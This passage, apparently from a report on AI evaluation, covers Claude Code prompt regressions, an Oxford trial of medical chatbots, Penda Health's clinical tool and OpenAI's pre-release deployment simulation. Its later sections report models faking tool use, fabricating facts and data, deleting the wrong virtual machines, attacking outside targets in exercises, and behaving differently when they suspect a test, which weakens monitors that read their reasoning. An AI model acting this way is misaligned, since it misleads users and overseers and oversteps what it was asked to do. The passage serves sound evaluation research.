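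Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes. An agent can write a syntax error, correct it when the program fails and still pass the test, but the user waits longer and pays for the extra steps. Counting errors along the way would have been more sensitive than checking only the final result. A simple program monitoring live output could have caught the stray Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its release process.

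Privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change. A dated list of every change, however minor, makes these connections easier to see.

### Testing the version that users get

A score predicts the behaviour of a released product only if the test runs that product. For an agent like Claude Code, this means installing the public version as a customer would, leaving the settings at their defaults, and sending requests to the live servers. The test should include long and old sessions in roughly the proportion that users have them. Testers can check for mismatches by recording exactly what the live product sends to the model and comparing it with what the test harness sends. Any difference in the prompt, the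 settings or the history is a reason to doubt the score.

Developers can't fully reproduce live traffic in a laboratory, and faults like the one in the choice of words depend on how busy the servers are, so they need to keep running a fixed set of test items on the production system after release. Running the same items through both the finished product and the API directly also helps locate a fault. The server faults of 2025 could have lowered both scores, while the changes of 2026 would have lowered only the product's. A company that buys access to a model can and should do the same with its own product, because its supplier may change something without its knowledge.

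Even with a matching setup, the tests would have missed the harm from the length limit if their tasks were too easy or too short. The mix of tasks also has to resemble real work.

### Anthropic's remedies and what happened next

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on production systems. Even if these evaluations worked as intended, they may not have helped in 2026. If they sent requests directly to the models, they would have bypassed Claude Code's prompt and its handling of old sessions.

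In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. Instructions written for one model would no longer apply to others. Any change that might make the agent less capable would have a trial period and be rolled out gradually. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

By July some of this was in place. Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that a designated owner had to approve every change to the system prompt, and that each model now had its own version. The team was also writing tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Wu said the team couldn't be completely confident that a new wording was an improvement, and that the tests didn't yet cover everything.

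By then the team had also made a far bigger change to the prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the team removed over 80% of the prompt's text for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic had also seen no loss when it tested the length limit in April, so this result is only as reliable as the new evaluations. The result is more plausible this time because the set of evaluations is broader and because OpenAI, in guidance that Willison quotes, says that shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own coding tests.

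*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the release process as of October. Staff use a change first, then users who have chosen the latest version, and later everyone else. This catches many faults early, but some staff are always using something different from the public version, so Anthropic needs others to use only what customers have.

Wang also reports that the share of code changes the team had to undo fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of changes more than doubled. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes in total. That share is also a poor guide to answer quality, because a team undoes only the changes it knows to be harmful, so a prompt line that lowers quality by 3% without anyone noticing counts as a success.

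A better check is to reintroduce a known fault and see whether the current process catches it. Anthropic did this with the code change that had deleted the model's reasoning, giving it to its automated reviewer again with the related code from other projects. Opus 4.7 found the mistake, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic could test its prompt evaluations the same way, by putting the 25-word limit back into a private copy of Claude Code.

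## The Oxford medical advice trial: testing a model alone and with people

Even a test of the exact product that customers get doesn't include the customers themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, then make sense of the reply and act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy remains after those steps. Andrew Bean, who led the trial at the University of Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier.

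### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of someone falling ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

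Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults judged up to two scenarios each as if they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used search engines or went straight to sites they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

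| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it | under 45% | under 45% | under 45% |

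According to the paper's abstract, people using the models did no better than the control group, but they were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the people with a chatbot named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

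The gap between the models and their users on naming conditions may be partly due to the scoring. It required only one correct condition and did not penalize wrong ones, so a model that lists five has more chances to be right than a person who lists one or two. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, and the gap there was smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

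### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone but in only 69% of conversations with participants. This drop of about 26 percentage points came from what people typed and how the models responded. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors' interviews are meant to draw out such information, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say.

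The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told them to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

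Even when a model suggested the right condition, people had trouble recognising it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In participants' final lists, 39% of the conditions were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the advice by how human the model appeared, and one noted that it "seemed pretty confident".

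### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted this result. One used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Some of the mismatch is noise, because tinnitus had only six exam questions and a score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 points. But noise can't explain why the exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons.

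The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, much better than real people. Their choices were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

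The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. A scenario that was 10 points easier than another for simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for people choosing a level of care. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores and people's scores were unrelated.

Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out customers' requests. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones, so a team can't correct agents' scores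 by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated shoppers were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

Simulators may still be good enough for choosing between assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. A team should compare a simulator with real users on the kind of task the team is testing before relying on it.

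### Would a newer chatbot do better?

All three models are from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks. But given the full description, these models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. More medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most five percentage points, so any large gain would have to come from better conversations.

A model that asks more questions might manage that. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google tested a chatbot that they had trained to ask for missing details. A group of 130 people used both this chatbot and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash for their own health questions, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them. That version also had a different screen layout, with the best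 answer so far in a separate column, which may have contributed to the higher ratings. More importantly, the study measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was right, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that the two can differ widely.

Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened or in pain. It's hard to say which effect is larger. This objection applies less to the comparison with the control group, because the people in that group were also pretending to be ill.

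Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still test new models alone. In October 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues published *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, a test of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases. The nearest thing to an update with real patients is a Google study in which 98 people in Boston talked to a chatbot up to five days before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison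 group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off than they would have been with a search engine.

### Penda Health: the same model, helping clinicians

GPT-4o was much more useful at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can choose whether to read a yellow alert but has to acknowledge a red one, which appears on screen. The patient never talks to the model, and the officer decides what to write down and what to do with the advice.

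*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large study of the tool. Penda randomly gave it to about half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, which began in March. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

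| Type of error | Reduction | Rate without the tool | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 34% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14, though about half of visits still had a treatment error. The ratings are fairly noisy, since two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it, but the doctors who rated the visits did not know who had the tool, which protects the comparison from most bias.

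Penda's staff had checked an earlier version on 100 real cases, rating 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none harmful. But clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct suggestions. Penda therefore made the tool run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. Advice that arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy was awkward to act on, because the clinician had already explained the treatment. Penda also cut the average response time to under three seconds and made red alerts rarer, because clinicians stop reading alerts that appear too often.

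These changes weren't enough on their own. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was about the same for clinicians without the tool, who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians with the tool and told each of them how they compared with their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate for clinicians without the tool stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, but the difference between those figures could be due to chance. Penda was also fixing the software during the first month, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching. The fall in unresolved alerts is better evidence that coaching helped.

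### Better decisions without a measurable gain in health

The 2025 study couldn't show that fewer errors made patients healthier. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference wasn't significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

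A later trial measured patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. But 2.2% of patients in the AI group had treatment failures, such as persistent symptoms, compared with 2.0% in the control group.

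Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The 23% figure is the fall in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Those differences matter because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The 95% interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds to an 8% rise, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

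One reason for the weak result is that most patients at such clinics recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Clinicians also didn't always take the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and 57% partly. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Medical training therefore doesn't remove the problem seen in the Oxford trial, where participants also ignored good advice.

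### Scores for answers and scores for outcomes

Two position papers from 2026 turn this pattern into a general claim. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that developers should measure utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of the AI:

Utility = capability with the AI − capability without it

In Oxford, the models alone beat the control group by about 48 points at naming conditions (95% against 47%). People using the models did about 13 points worse than the control group, though a developer might have expected them to gain much of the models' advantage. In Nairobi, AI assistance improved clinicians' decisions, but any benefit to patients' health was too small to measure. It therefore has to be clear whose capability a study measures, and at what. METR's maintainers made a similar distinction when they rejected code that had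 passed its tests.

The claim is easy to overstate. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort their 28 cases from education, health care, software and law by type of failure, so we can't tell from them how often good scores carry over to users. The Penda study is a partial counterexample, since the model gave mostly sound advice and clinicians made fewer errors.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a narrower and more convincing argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They treat a released system's behaviour as depending on the model, the software around it and the setting, including who uses it. Testing the model alone can't distinguish between two products built on the same model. One might answer a question about mixing drugs immediately, while the other first asks what else the patient takes. The Oxford and Penda studies both used GPT-4o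 and got very different results, but they also gave it different tasks and probably used different versions of it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that none of the 11 benchmarks they examined scored whether an answer helps the user check it, which was the help the Oxford participants needed. A developer can't assume that a standard instruction will make a model give this help, because the same prompt raised one model's score for it to the maximum and had no effect on another's.

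Testing with people can be inexpensive if the trial measures their decisions. To detect a gap like the one in the Oxford trial, 34% against 47%, with 80% power, a team would need about 220 people in each group, each given one scenario. At Oxford's rate of £2.25 per participant, paying them would cost about £1,000. Few teams could run a trial with 139,000 patients, so most will have to measure decisions and avoid describing better decisions as better health.

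## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting behaviour from past conversations

A company with millions of users can learn what people type from their past conversations, without recruiting anyone. OpenAI replays some of these conversations with a new model to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened.

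### Replaying a conversation with a new model

The method has six steps.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new model writes its own reply, in software that imitates ChatGPT.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
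5. An LLM judge, with fixed instructions for each known kind, labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, OpenAI runs the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

This resembles shadow running, but with stored messages instead of live ones. OpenAI samples the messages at random, so their mix is close to that of real use.

The audit in the fourth step addresses the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where its tests didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong. Williams and colleagues tried the audit on GPT-5.1, which had a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit would have found this before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common and OpenAI already knew about it, so this one success is weak evidence of how well the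 audit would find rarer or subtler faults.

### The test on four releases

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files.

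OpenAI compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was its usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

Simulation did well at forecasting whether a fault would become more or less common. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. These cases come from three releases and cover only harmful content, since the difficult prompts don't test for deception. Simulation was right in all seven cases that the difficult prompts got right and in five more, a difference that is not quite significant on an exact McNemar's test (p = 0.06). Three of those five cases concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts,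 so the scores couldn't be used to forecast a change.

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and last year's rates would also separate the common faults from the rare ones.

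### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
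| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were very accurate. The last three predicted that faults would become less common, but those faults became more common. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 faults, simulation was not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66), though it was closer for 11 of them.

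Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where its forecast was closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of them. That comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor on those faults. A developer also can't identify those faults before release, and can see only which rates the simulation forecasts will change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction and three moved the other way.

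The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20. The second set came after the release, but it was still blind because the team didn't look at the results until the next day. The March forecasts did not significantly beat forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had weakened the rival forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They don't count the corrected result as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes.

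OpenAI had also published forecasts when it released GPT-5.4. It expected 99.9534% of replies to comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The measured rate was 63.4 per 100,000. The improved simulation forecast 36.5, which was further off than the original forecast.

### An unfaithful simulation or different conversations?

A forecast can fail because the test software doesn't behave like ChatGPT, or because people write different things to the new model. The researchers separated these causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in behaviour came from the test environment or from chance. Comparing this replay with the original, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, showed the effect of changing the conversations.

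The two errors multiply. For example, if a fault's real rate is 20 per 100,000 and replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, the environment has halved the rate. If replaying the old conversations gives 15, the older messages have raised it by half. The forecast of 15 is only 25% too low because the errors partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. The researchers mainly blame the software they used to generate replies. It differed from ChatGPT's, so the test left out part of the product, as happened with Claude Code. They have since fixed the software.

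The conversations matter less but are harder to control. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

A developer can also cancel some of the environment's error by comparing simulations of two models. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's measured rate of 56.0 suggests a fall of about a third. The real rate rose by 13%, so comparing the two simulations gave a much closer estimate.

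OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and released the model because the rate was still low. It flagged changes at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. With 20 kinds of fault, about two would be flagged by chance even if none of the rates had changed.

The simulation itself had become more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. But the company had changed the software so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It has said it will prioritise such checks. Until it does them, GPT-5.4 is the only release for which outsiders can compare a full set of blind forecasts with the results.

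### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and the files and services those calls depend on have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another LLM write the tools' responses. They gave it four aids:

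- the record of the original job, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a job and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might pick the simulated ending less often. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time.

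OpenAI has used this method on its own staff's coding jobs. The simulation forecast an increase in severe misbehaviour (actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring of the staff's real use found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it deleted three others. The match between the forecast and real use is good evidence for the method, though some of the replayed jobs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI wasn't forecasting only from the old model's work.

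In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 jobs with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The judge flagged severe misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's jobs and 34 of Astra's, or 53% fewer. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference in what the judge could see is harder to rule out. The judge relied on the model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra's reasoning was shorter and revealed less. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's severe faults but only 50% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 68, and most of the improvement would disappear. The real effect is probably smaller, because many severe acts, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

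### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it expects to be graded, its test score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Real conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", their term for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

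| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Tests of ability | Tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–29% | 62–76% |

The tests of ability included SWE-bench and competition mathematics. The alignment tests gave a model chances to cheat, deceive or sabotage its work. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

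A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all the competition mathematics problems as tests, but its reasoning showed metagaming on only 1.5% of them.

Models suspected they were being tested slightly less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. One reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more in real use than in a simulation without realistic tools. Less suspicion in a simulation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it reproduces real use more accurately.

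### Does awareness change behaviour?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity related to fake or suspicious content inside its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, the share of replies that mentioned being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing the patterns may have affected the model in other ways too, so lower awareness may not explain the whole rise, but the original score of 0% still made the model look better aligned than it was.

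Training can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training run in which this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo later found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because of Astra's awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

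Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets. It did so in 60 of 499 runs of one version, which didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published these findings.

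Test awareness remains a problem for newer models even when the test replays real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding jobs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original jobs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every job in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Astra's stated awareness therefore doesn't explain its better result, but this check can't detect awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

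OpenAI considers the 42% success rate of simulated endings a better measure of realism than these awareness figures, because the original jobs came from a mix of models. But the 42% rate measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can detect when it compares two endings, and Astra may pick up on other clues while it works. OpenAI could check this by measuring Astra's awareness in real coding jobs of the same kind.

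### Faults too rare to appear

If a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million conversations, or three divided by the fault's rate. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the fault would occur about 50 times a week.

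A fault that occurs only once in the sample may be missed, because the audit also has to detect it. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 conversations, and their audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. That threshold assumes the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times. To be almost certain of appearing that often, a fault has to be common enough to average about 20 cases per 700,000 conversations, or 2.9 per 100,000. A fault just below the threshold could still affect more than 14,000 of the 500 million weekly conversations.

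OpenAI says its method can forecast known faults that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts for faults somewhat more common than that are still imprecise because they rest on few cases. The forecast rate for calculator hacking, 1.7 per 100,000, amounts to only three or four cases in 200,000 replies.

Testing more of the risky conversations can help. Suppose the one-in-ten-million fault occurs only in conversations about a certain subject, 1% of the total. It then occurs once in every 100,000 of those conversations, so a million replays of them would contain about ten cases. The team would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the overall rate. But someone has to guess the right subject, and any fault that occurs elsewhere stays hidden. OpenAI has since described a tool called LASER that searches for the conversations most worth testing.

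Old conversations can't reveal faults that depend on something new, no matter how many a team replays. If a new model can make purchases and the old one couldn't, no stored conversation will show the new model buying the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

### One reply at a time

The simulation replaces only the last reply, so everything before it still comes from the old model. As with shadow running, this could hide faults that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence.

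In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The error analysis also limits how much this shortcut could have mattered for GPT-5.4. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the earlier replies were its own, and the users were reacting to those replies. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

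The shortcut is riskier for agents that work alone for hours, because a series of steps can do harm even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents, and later wrote that an evaluation should match the "horizon length" of real work, meaning how long the jobs last.

### WildChat: can outsiders do the same?

Outside testers don't have ChatGPT's private conversations or the models' full reasoning, which the judge uses to detect deception. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute for the private conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the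 results with real traffic.

In the main paper's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak basis for choosing between two models on a single fault. When tested on WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, even though nothing like it existed when people wrote those messages.

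For the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. When the model's reasoning was hidden from the judge, the average error for deception and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant. For one fault, concealing uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

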